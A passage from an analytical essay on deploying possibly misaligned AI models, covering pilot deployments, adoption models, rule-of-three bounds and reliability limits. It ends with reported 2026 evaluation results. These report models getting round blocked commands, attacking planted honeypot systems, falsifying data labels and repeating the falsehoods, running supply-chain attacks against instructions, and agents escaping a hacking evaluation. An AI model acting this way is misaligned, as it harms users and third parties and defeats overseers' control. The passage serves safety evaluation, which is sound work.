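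A developer that looked only one month ahead would refuse the pilot at any prior above 4 per cent, because the expected cost of incidents in that month would exceed the 10 it saves. The gap between 4 and 68 per cent comes from being able to stop after one incident. But if the first incident costs 100,000, the cutoff falls to about 1 per cent, and if it is an irrecoverable catastrophe, stopping afterwards doesn't help. The case for learning from a pilot therefore assumes that misalignment will show up in small failures before it causes a large one.

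In Keller and Rady's model, the machine is as large in trial use as in full use. A developer with a small pilot must also decide when to release the AI model to everyone. Suppose the damage figures are those of the worked example and each further month of piloting causes a loss of 2 through delay. If the current probability of misalignment is q, incidents expose the AI model at a rate of q × r per month. Each exposure avoids a loss of 1,000 from full release but involves 50 in pilot harm, a net benefit of 950. With r = 0.5, continuing the pilot is worthwhile while q × 0.5 × 950 exceeds 2, or while q is above about 0.42 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, q falls to that level after about six and a half months without an incident.

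Sound models also cause incidents, if only because staff may mistake an ordinary error for misalignment. Keller and Rady also cover this case, and note that a user may still be confident enough to continue after a breakdown. Suppose sound models cause an incident every twenty months and misaligned ones every two months, so that an incident has a likelihood ratio of 10. On the first day of the pilot, an incident would raise the probability of misalignment from 10 to 53 per cent. After six months without an incident, the probability is 0.74 per cent, and the same incident would raise it to only about 7 per cent. That is below the worked example's release limit of 9.1 per cent, so by this arithmetic the developer need not withdraw the model. Real incidents vary in how strongly they indicate misalignment, though, and a flagrant breach could have a likelihood ratio far above 10.

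### Letting another developer go first

If several developers have similar models, each can learn from the others' pilots. Bolton and Harris (1999), whose analysis Keller and Rady take up, identified two opposing effects in this situation. The free-rider effect arises because information from a trial is a public good, so each player would rather someone else ran the trial. But a player may also experiment more in the hope that good results will lead the others to experiment too, which they call the encouragement effect. Free-riding dominates in Bolton and Harris's model and, according to Keller and Rady, in theirs as well.

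With the figures from the last example, Keller and Rady's formulas show how strong free-riding can be. At a prior of 20 per cent, a lone developer would run its pilot at full scale. Two developers who behave alike would each run a pilot at about 18 per cent of full scale, so together they would learn at little more than a third of the lone developer's speed. Each would scale back once the prior exceeded 7.6 per cent, whereas a lone developer would run a full pilot at priors up to 68 per cent. Encouragement has little effect in this example, raising the prior at which all experimenting ends from 68 to about 69 per cent. If the two developers cooperated and shared the costs, both would run full pilots at priors up to 81 per cent.

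These results assume that every developer sees the others' incidents and that the models are either all sound or all misaligned. But companies may not disclose what went wrong, and their models may share training methods without sharing faults, so a rival's incident-free pilot is weaker evidence than a developer's own. The analysis also leaves out the reward for reaching the market first, which could easily outweigh the incentive to go second. If developers agreed to publish their incidents, each pilot would be more useful to everyone, but each developer would also have more reason to wait for the others.

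### Two models of AI adoption that disagree

Economists have applied both kinds of learning to the question of how fast a whole economy should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time supplies the evidence. Their new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and if the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As long as no disaster arrives, the planner's belief that one is coming falls at the rate

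λ × μ × (1 − μ)

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous and λ is how often such disasters arrive. This is the bad-news formula again, written as a speed. Keller and Rady's version multiplies it by the amount of experimenting, so the belief stands still if nobody experiments. In Acemoglu and Lensman's version it falls at the same speed whether every industry has adopted AI or none has. They call this a simplification but defend it on the ground that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

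Their planner adopts the technology slowly, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. In one example, the prior probability of disaster is 20 per cent, the danger of a disastrous technology takes 20 years on average to become apparent, and half the industries using it could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth justifies more caution because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay sacrifices little of the long-run benefit. By the bad-news formula, 40 years without bad news lower the probability of disaster from 20 to 3.3 per cent. The pilot described earlier, with an incident every two months, provides evidence 120 times as fast.

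Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning and got a different answer. In Gans's model there are two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a damage d that is larger than b. The planner can learn of the harm before the second period only by adopting AI in the first, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted. If the planner can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once as long as the prior is at most

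(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own proof leads to a plus.) With a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner unable to learn would adopt only at priors below 25 per cent. The planner who learns by adopting goes ahead at priors up to 39 per cent. At 30 per cent it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.63 from continuing if AI proves harmless.

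If adoption is irreversible, learning moderates the planner's choice in Gans's model. An optimistic planner, who would otherwise adopt everything, holds some back in case the news is bad. With the same numbers, it adopts fully only at priors below 15 per cent. A mildly pessimistic planner, who would otherwise adopt nothing, adopts some in order to learn, and at a prior of 26 per cent it adopts about half. Gans also adds Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning to the model, calling it "lab learning". Lab learning never speeds up adoption. It delays adoption by an optimistic planner who cannot reverse it, and otherwise leaves first-period adoption unchanged.

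The two models differ mainly over where evidence comes from, and Acemoglu and Lensman concede that experiments in a few industries might be justified if early adoption taught people about misuse. Neither paper is specifically about misaligned AI. Gans argues that laboratory study works when its subject behaves the same way outside, as drugs and buildings do, and works less well when harm depends on how people respond. An agent whose behaviour changes with its permissions, or with whether it recognises a test, fits Gans's description of what laboratories handle badly. But some things such an agent might do, such as copying its weights to outside hardware, are as irreversible as any harm in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The developer's position therefore seems closest to the case in which evidence comes from use and some harm is permanent. In that case, partial adoption is the best choice in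 Gans's model over a wide range of priors.

### How small a trial can be

Gans's reversible case gives no support to a small trial. Suppose the prior probability of harm is 30 per cent, and a tenth of the economy adopts AI without any harm appearing. The probability of harm falls only to 28 per cent, and the planner would continue only if it fell to 25. The planner has therefore accepted an expected loss and learned nothing that changes its decision. In this example a trial must cover at least 22 per cent of the economy before it can change the decision, and if a trial is worth running, the best size is the whole economy. Yet in an article for a general audience, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. That advice requires the further assumption that a small trial reveals more about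 harm than its share of the economy would suggest.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make that assumption explicit. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to all, and the chance of getting informative evidence is

(m / κ)^α

where m is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number that would make information certain, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, a trial with 1 per cent of κ users has a 10 per cent chance of being informative, so the first users teach much more than the later ones. When full release looks harmful on present expectations but the developer could still reverse it, some trial is then always worthwhile. (Guerreiro and colleagues leave out fixed costs and note that including them would make some algorithms not worth testing.) If release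 is irreversible, later evidence has no use and the reason for a trial disappears.

The best trial size depends on the ratio of the expected future gain from information to the expected net harm per user. With α at one half, halving that ratio cuts the best trial to a quarter of its size. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers bear only part of the harm and are more optimistic than society about its extent, so developers run larger trials than would be best for everyone. Free-riding has the opposite effect and makes trials too small. Taxes on harm fail to correct the oversized trials, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay them and a regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a mandatory limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or refuse wider release.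 They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of the limited trial in their model.

A pilot's design matters as much as its size. If a trial's chance of revealing misalignment rises in proportion to its number of users, as in Gans's model, a developer learns little from a pilot with 1 per cent of users. A small pilot can be more informative if the developer monitors it carefully or chooses users whose work gives the model the affordances that matter, though such users may also have more to lose.

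### How fast evidence arrives without deployment

The case for waiting depends on how quickly evidence arrives, and nobody has measured that for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) addresses this gap with a model in which a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI systems more capable and research that makes them safer. A regulator wants to limit both the monthly chance of catastrophe and the delay, in case a rival catches up. Gan takes the main numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario. In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent over 18 months of rapid progress.

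In this scenario the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. The regulator will accept a delay of 12 months beyond the 18, so the laboratory has at most 30 months. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. The required productivity is actually higher, because the laboratory must also spend some of its computing power on building the model.

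Gan's main proposal is to do the safety research first and then develop the model at the original speed. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to repeat the original schedule. It can use the rest to continue safety research. If research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. At the productivity the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of research is enough and customers lose 4.1 per cent. But if research is much less productive, a year's wait will not provide the protection the regulator promised.

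Waiting in this model means carrying out a large research programme, much as Fisher and Hanemann's forest needs biologists to study it. A developer that only shelves its model and hopes for better methods is relying on others to do that research. Gan also distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of running the present one. A pause stops the first but not the second if customers keep using the existing model.

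### Waiting for a better test in the worked example

The waiting option can now go into the worked example. Suppose a later test will catch 70 per cent of misaligned models, between today's 40 per cent and the pilot's 80. It has the same false-alarm rate and the same fee of 1 as today's test, and waiting for it costs d in lost benefit whether or not the model is misaligned. With a prior of 5 per cent, waiting gains 29.25 − d over immediate release. The pilot gains 33.25 minus a twentieth of the pilot harm. Waiting therefore beats the pilot only when

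pilot harm > 80 + 20d

At the original pilot harm of 50, the pilot is better than waiting even if delay causes no loss. If delay causes a loss of 5, waiting is better once the pilot harm exceeds 180, and if the loss is 10, once the harm exceeds 280. Each unit of loss from delay justifies 20 more units of pilot harm, because the loss is certain but the harm occurs only if the model is misaligned, which has a probability of one in twenty. With a prior of 10 per cent, each unit would justify only 10 more units of harm.

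Waiting is harder to justify if the developer runs today's test before the pilot. If the results are independent, waiting is then better only when the pilot harm exceeds about 87 + 33d. If the loss from delay exceeds 15, waiting is worse than using today's test alone.

A developer that waits for the better test can still run a pilot afterwards. At a prior of 30 per cent, a pass on that test leaves a 12 per cent probability of misalignment, which is too high for release but low enough for a pilot. Waiting and then piloting gains 38.2 − d, compared with 15.5 for today's test followed by a pilot, so a developer with this prior should wait as long as d, the loss from delay, is less than about 23. Without the better test, no sequence of test and pilot is worth running once the prior exceeds about 36 per cent, and the developer can only hold the model back. Waiting for the better test and piloting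 after a pass raises that limit to about 53 per cent if delay causes no loss, and to a lower figure if it does.

The table summarises the conditions using figures from the worked example, with a prior of 5 per cent except where a row varies it. The row for the prior uses the original pilot harm of 50. Its first two ranges assume that the developer expects no better test, and its range for waiting assumes that the developer runs a pilot after the model passes the better test. In the other rows, waiting means releasing the model without a pilot after it passes that test.

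| Condition | Favours a small deployment now | Favours more laboratory testing first | Favours waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of misalignment | About 0.9 to 5.4 per cent | About 5.4 to 36 per cent, with a pilot after a pass | Above about 36 per cent, up to 53 if the delay costs nothing |
| Reversibility | The developer can stop the pilot and repair the damage | The damage would be costly but limited | The damage would be permanent and large |
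| Speed of passive learning | Slow, or the evidence comes only from use | Slow, but today's tests still catch some misaligned models | Fast, with a much better test due soon |
| Cost of delay (d) | High, if pilot harm is modest | Above 15, if a pilot would be too harmful | Low |
| Pilot harm | Below about 69 | Between about 69 and 87 + 33d, with a pilot after a pass | Above about 87 + 33d, if d is below 15 |

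## How much a run without incidents can show

In the last section's hypothetical pilot, a misaligned model caused incidents at a known rate. But a developer running a real pilot knows only how many tasks the model has finished without an incident, and wants to know how high the incident rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of tasks, and each task is an independent trial, like the roll of a die. The chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is so high that this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean run would be surprising, and the developer can set such rates aside. The boundary is the value of p at which

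(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n tasks without an incident, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer needs 30,000 tasks without an incident to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, and 1.5 million to bring it down to 2 in a million.

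By the same arithmetic, catching 80 per cent of misaligned models, as the pilot in the worked example did, takes about 1.6/p independent tasks. If a misaligned model misbehaves on 1 task in 10,000, the pilot needs about 16,000 tasks. If it misbehaves on 2 in a million, a pilot of that size catches only 3 per cent of misaligned models. Reaching the 47 per cent at which the pilot beat the laboratory test would take about 320,000 tasks.

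### Tasks that are not independent

Suppose 300 engineers each give the model 100 tasks and nothing goes wrong. If the misbehaviour depends on something about an engineer's computer, such as a stored password that the model can read, then either all of that engineer's tasks carry the risk or none do. In that case the pilot amounts to 300 trials rather than 30,000, and as many as 1 computer in 100 could still trigger the misbehaviour. If the trigger is instead something that all 300 engineers share, such as the company's own software, the pilot is close to a single trial. With n = 1, the exact formula excludes only misbehaviour rates above 95 per cent.

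*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work in a user's workspace, accounts for this kind of dependence. Its test cases come from 76 source tasks, and it estimates the uncertainty in its results by randomly resampling whole source tasks, with all their cases, instead of individual cases. A developer could resample users or teams in the same way, but only after some failures have occurred, because resampling a clean record always gives another clean record. Until then, the developer can count users or settings instead of tasks and apply the rule of three to that smaller number.

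### Limits from safety engineering

Engineers met this problem when software began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect working shows to someone with no other grounds for confidence. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

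t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that a system will double its record of hours without a failure is therefore one half, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. The same formula applies to tasks. After a pilot of 30,000 tasks without a failure, the probability that the release will handle 30 million more without one is about 0.1 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A pilot will almost never trigger such a fault, but a release that keeps 10,000 copies running will trigger each one about every six months. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long period without failures. A developer that adjusts its model halfway through a pilot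 therefore can't simply add the clean tasks from before the change to those from after it.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. By their calculation, waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years when running one copy and 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once.

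They also examined a popular way round the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs every second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority in any hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. To establish independence by experiment, engineers would have to measure joint failures as rare as the system failures they were trying to rule out. A developer that puts several monitors on a pilot and multiplies their miss rates is also assuming independence.

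In the best-known calculation, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far self-driving cars must travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, measuring their rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

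Strong prior evidence helps less than one might hope. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that someone who is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million miles, instead of the 275 million.

Critics object that these calculations assume an unchanging car on unchanging roads. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply to one such critic on an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) agrees that this assumption is normally wrong. But it is also the most favourable assumption, because every mile driven then counts fully as evidence, so a safety claim that fails even under it is certainly too optimistic.

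More common failures are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock point out that a few million miles would be enough to measure the rate of injuries, since drivers cause 77 per 100 million miles. Similarly, a pilot deployment of a few thousand varied tasks can show whether a model deletes failing checks once in every 500 tasks.

### Expanding in steps

Companies start with a small deployment and expand if nothing goes wrong, rather than testing a car for 400 years before selling it. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much expansion a clean record justifies. They ask how much further a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit, and they call that amount of operation the confidence horizon. Finding it is a more modest goal than showing that the system is safe for its whole lifetime.

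The calculation starts from P, the prior probability that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. If it does have a fault, nobody knows how often it will fail, so Bishop and colleagues use whichever failure rate makes the forecast worst. Suppose P is 90 per cent and a model has completed 1,000 tasks without a mishap. The chance of at least one mishap in the next 5,000 is at most about 6 per cent. The worst case is a faulty model that fails about once in 2,700 tasks, because one that failed much more often would probably have failed already, and one that failed much less often would probably get through the next 5,000 too.

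To be 95 per cent confident that the next stage will pass without a mishap, the developer needs P to be at least 92 per cent if that stage is five times as large as all deployment so far, or 82 per cent if it is the same size. If P is 50 per cent, the next stage can be only a fifth as large as the deployment so far.

If P, the probability that the model is faultless, is 92 per cent, a developer could expand from 1,000 tasks in total to 6,000, then to 36,000, 216,000 and about 1.3 million, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a mishap at each stage. However far the expansion goes, the chance of at least one mishap is at most 8 per cent, because only a faulty model can fail and the chance that the model is faulty is 8 per cent.

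This is far more encouraging than Littlewood and Strigini's result, in which a large expansion almost certainly ends in failure. The results differ because Littlewood and Strigini's prior rules out a failure rate of exactly zero, whereas Bishop and colleagues start from a 92 per cent chance that the rate is zero. Strigini, who co-wrote both papers, says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

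A developer has few obvious sources for a P of 92 per cent. One could be its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all n earlier products of a method succeeded, and nothing else is known, the next will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 92 per cent, a developer would need 11 predecessors, all built the same way and all known to be sound. Another source could be thorough checking before release, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, warn that such assessments can be badly wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

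The method has other demanding assumptions. The system must stay the same, future tasks must resemble past ones, and no mishap can have occurred, since a single one removes all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may hold for a self-driving truck in a mine, but for a car on public roads only over short periods between upgrades. They note that a car's record in summer doesn't show how it will perform in winter. An AI model is more like the car if its developer revises it every few weeks and its users keep finding new tasks for it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later research that uses evidence from before a change to the system to assess the changed system, if there is reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

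A failure rate of exactly zero is also implausible for a system that learned its behaviour from data. Bishop and colleagues suggest relying instead on prior confidence that the rate is below some tiny value. This works as long as failures at that rate would add negligible risk. If a sound model may misbehave once in 10 million tasks, the approach works for 100,000 tasks, where such failures add a risk of about 1 per cent, but is useless for 100 million.

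Even where the assumptions hold, a developer that expands quickly gets less time to react. A fivefold horizon lasts five times as long as the pilot has run if the number of users stays constant, but only about 1.45 times as long if use has grown linearly from zero and keeps growing at the same rate.

### Known and unknown triggers

Laboratory evaluators can avoid most of this waiting if they know what triggers the misbehaviour. Suppose a model cheats 1 time in 10 when given a deadline it cannot meet, and 1 real task in 1,000 has such a deadline. The model then cheats on 1 task in 10,000 in ordinary use, and a pilot needs about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it cheat at least once. Evaluators who put an impossible deadline in every test need only about 30 trials for the same chance. They also avoid the real incidents, three on average, that the pilot would produce.

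Laboratory evaluators don't need to know the exact trigger. If they can list 200 candidates that include the right one, testing each 30 times takes 6,000 trials, a fifth of the pilot's size. With 1,000 candidates, the test would be as large as the pilot.

More trials do not help if the trigger is not on the list of scenarios. Suppose evaluators have a 40 per cent chance of including it, which is the detection rate of the laboratory test in the worked example, and sound models never cheat. Thirty clean trials of every scenario then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. A million more trials of the same scenarios would lower it only to 0.60, because 60 per cent of misaligned models would pass however long the test ran. A pilot has no such floor if its users' tasks include the trigger at its natural rate, because the trigger then comes up about 30 times in 30,000 tasks, whether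 or not anyone has thought of it.

### Forecasting rare failures from a smaller sample

A test normally records only whether the model misbehaved and discards how close it came. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to use that discarded information. It notes that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

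Their method gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it will show the bad behaviour. Evaluators can estimate it by asking the same query many times, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Most values are tiny, but a few are larger, and much of the risk lies in those few. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

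ψ = −log(−log p)

and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The theory of extreme values gives reason to expect a straight line at the top end. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate, say, the worst query in 100,000 from a sample of 1,000.

The test of these forecasts used large numbers of model-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

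Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts of misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, casting it as an assistant in sales, medicine and other fields. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding being switched off or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the smaller sample had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, which are the cases a developer would most want to forecast. Forecasts of how many sets of instructions would make the misaligned answer the likelier one were wrong by about a factor of ten. They caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

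The method lets a developer learn more from a given sample, including one from a pilot or from replayed conversations, but it does not make the sample more representative. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same source and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. The forecast can still fail if a trigger is absent from the sample. If a model never misbehaves without the trigger and nearly always does with it, a developer cannot predict the jump in misbehaviour from the scores of ordinary queries. Developers can instead search for inputs that cause the behaviour, but Jones and colleagues note that such searches can miss it by exploring the wrong kind of input.

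### What to divide by

When incidents occur, their number means little without the number of opportunities for them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* makes this argument about American crash reports for automated cars. A company whose cars drive more miles, or on harder roads, will report more crashes even if its cars are safer. One study of Waymo's cars could make a better comparison with human drivers because it had both the number of crashes and the distance driven, 7.14 million miles with no human driver. That comparison still depends on matching the places and conditions in which the Waymo cars and the human drivers drove.

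The conclusion can depend on which tasks are counted in the denominator. Suppose a pilot completes 10,000 tasks without an incident, but the model had permission to send messages outside the company in only 200 of them. The upper bound on the incident rate is 0.03 per cent for all tasks and 1.5 per cent for tasks with that permission. If every user will have the permission after release, the 1.5 per cent figure is the relevant one.

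Task length also matters. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misbehaving at each step, it will misbehave on about 1 task in 5,000 when tasks take 20 steps and about 1 in 50 when they take 2,000. A rate per task from a pilot of short jobs would therefore be much too low for long ones. A rate per step or per hour transfers better, unless long tasks are riskier for some other reason.

Developers must also decide how to count unfinished or ambiguous runs. *AgentS4D* divides one of its rates by every scheduled run and another by only those with a conclusive result. Dropping inconclusive runs can change the rate a company gets from the same log. The number of incidents found also depends on monitoring, since a developer that records more of what its model does will find more of them.

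### Losses too rare for a pilot

So far every incident has counted the same, but the damage from a misaligned model could range from a wasted afternoon to a disaster. Suppose such a model causes three kinds of incident, at the illustrative rates below, and the pilot has 30,000 independent tasks.

| Loss per incident | Rate | Chance that the pilot contains one | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
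| 1 | 1 in 1,000 tasks | Almost certain | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 26 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million tasks | 0.3 per cent | 90 per cent |

Statisticians call such a distribution of losses heavy-tailed. In about three out of four pilots, the developer would see some 30 small incidents and nothing else. If it used the pilot's average loss to estimate the loss after release, the estimate would be about a hundredth of the true figure. A pilot ten times as large would still have only a 3 per cent chance of containing the worst kind of incident. In the worked example, the loss of 1,000 from releasing a misaligned model is an average of this sort, and a pilot could not have measured it.

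Doubt about how often a system fails can also dominate the expected risk, and a pilot does help to reduce that doubt. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2025) imagines engineers who are 90 per cent sure that a system has a 1 in 10 million chance of a mishap per mission, but allow a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from that 10 per cent chance. A system that fails on 1 mission in 100 would probably have a mishap soon, so 300 clean missions would, by Bayes' rule, lower the average to about 1 in 18,000.

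A run of that length can't do the same for a disaster that happens once in 10 million tasks. The developer can instead count milder events that might lead to one. Bishop and colleagues allow a breach of a safety limit to count as a mishap even if it caused no accident, but they note that engineers may have to count only serious accidents because only those appear in the logs. A pilot deployment of an AI model avoids this problem if its monitoring records every breach, including blocked attempts to use a forbidden password. For self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues call the link between such events and actual accidents a major concern, and an AI model might cause a disaster without any milder breach beforehand.

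A developer can also withhold the permissions that would make the largest losses possible, in both the pilot and the release. The pilot's clean record then applies to the model with the permissions it will have in release. If the developer later grants the withheld permissions, the count of clean tasks used in the rule of three must restart from zero, because the model did none of the earlier tasks with those permissions.

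## What controlled tests find, and why they miss things

Laboratory test results depend on which situations testers build and how convincing those situations are. By 2026, developers were combining several kinds of test before each release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable widely released model at the time and compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a model the company offered only to selected partners.

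### How developers build the tests

The simplest tests put the model in a single situation where something blocks it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model can block a command it judges unsafe and tell the first model not to try anything similar. One test starts just after such a refusal, and the model fails if it tries a similar command again or gets round the block. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol failed in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, and Astra never failed. Another test uses ordinary barriers, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way past them in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent, mostly where little was at stake. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them.

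In a honeypot test, which adds a temptation to break the rules, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no authority to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately.

Longer tests need an environment that responds to what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a version of the auditing program Inspect Petri in which other language models wrote every tool response, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real network. OpenAI also placed Astra in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. Every task could be completed safely.

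Developers can gather some evidence without designing new scenarios. A model attempts many tasks during training, and developers can search the transcripts for cheating. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview and also monitored the model's internal activity across training transcripts on a large scale. It used readings of that activity to analyse destructive actions and two cases in which the model had covered up something it had done. Such readings may help when behaviour is ambiguous because, as OpenAI notes, it can be hard to tell an honest mistake from deliberate sabotage by looking only at a model's actions.

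Outside testers bring their own scenarios but often have little time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could read its reasoning for two of them. In a simulated research job on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions after these runs, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person. When Apollo's instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

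### An attack in a simulation

AISI's main test of Astra simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. AISI modelled it on real cases of AI models carrying out supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity. OpenAI's card, published earlier the same month, gives a lower rate from AISI's test, 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs), so the rate may depend considerably on how AISI set up or scored the runs.

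OpenAI would probably have learned less about this from a small pilot. Few employees give a model a nearly impossible hacking exercise, the classifiers would normally be on, and one completed attack would have put malicious code into real software. In the simulation, AISI could study dozens of attacks from beginning to end without harming anyone.

AISI could also change the instructions and repeat the test. When it ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number of attacks fell from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500. Most of the attacks therefore depended on an ambiguity that a developer can remove. With only two cases left, the remaining rate is uncertain and could be as high as about 1.4 per cent.

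### Tests and release decisions

OpenAI released Astra despite this result. It pointed to its safeguards, including misalignment monitoring whenever the released model uses tools, and to its other tests, on most of which Astra did better than Sol. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the suspension to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models.

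In April 2026, test results also led Anthropic to decide against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available, more because of the model's abilities than because of misalignment. Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had trained, on almost every available measure. But it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, and attackers could have used that skill after a general release. Anthropic added that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

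A test can also affect the earlier decision to let staff use a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that Astra and similar models go through before internal use. OpenAI introduced it after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a hacking evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a test comes early enough to prevent the harm during staff use that METR warned about.

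### One model, opposite verdicts

OpenAI concluded from its assessment that Astra was better aligned than Sol. The table gives failure rates, in per cent, from seven of the tests. Astra failed less often than Sol in six and more often in the seventh.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or getting round a blocked command | 5 | 0 |
| Persisting after a warning or access error | 64 | 19 |
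| Attacking a planted system during a hacking exercise | 55.4 | 0 |
| Following improper instructions on a planted message board | 52 | 0 |
| Causing an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8 | 3.4 |
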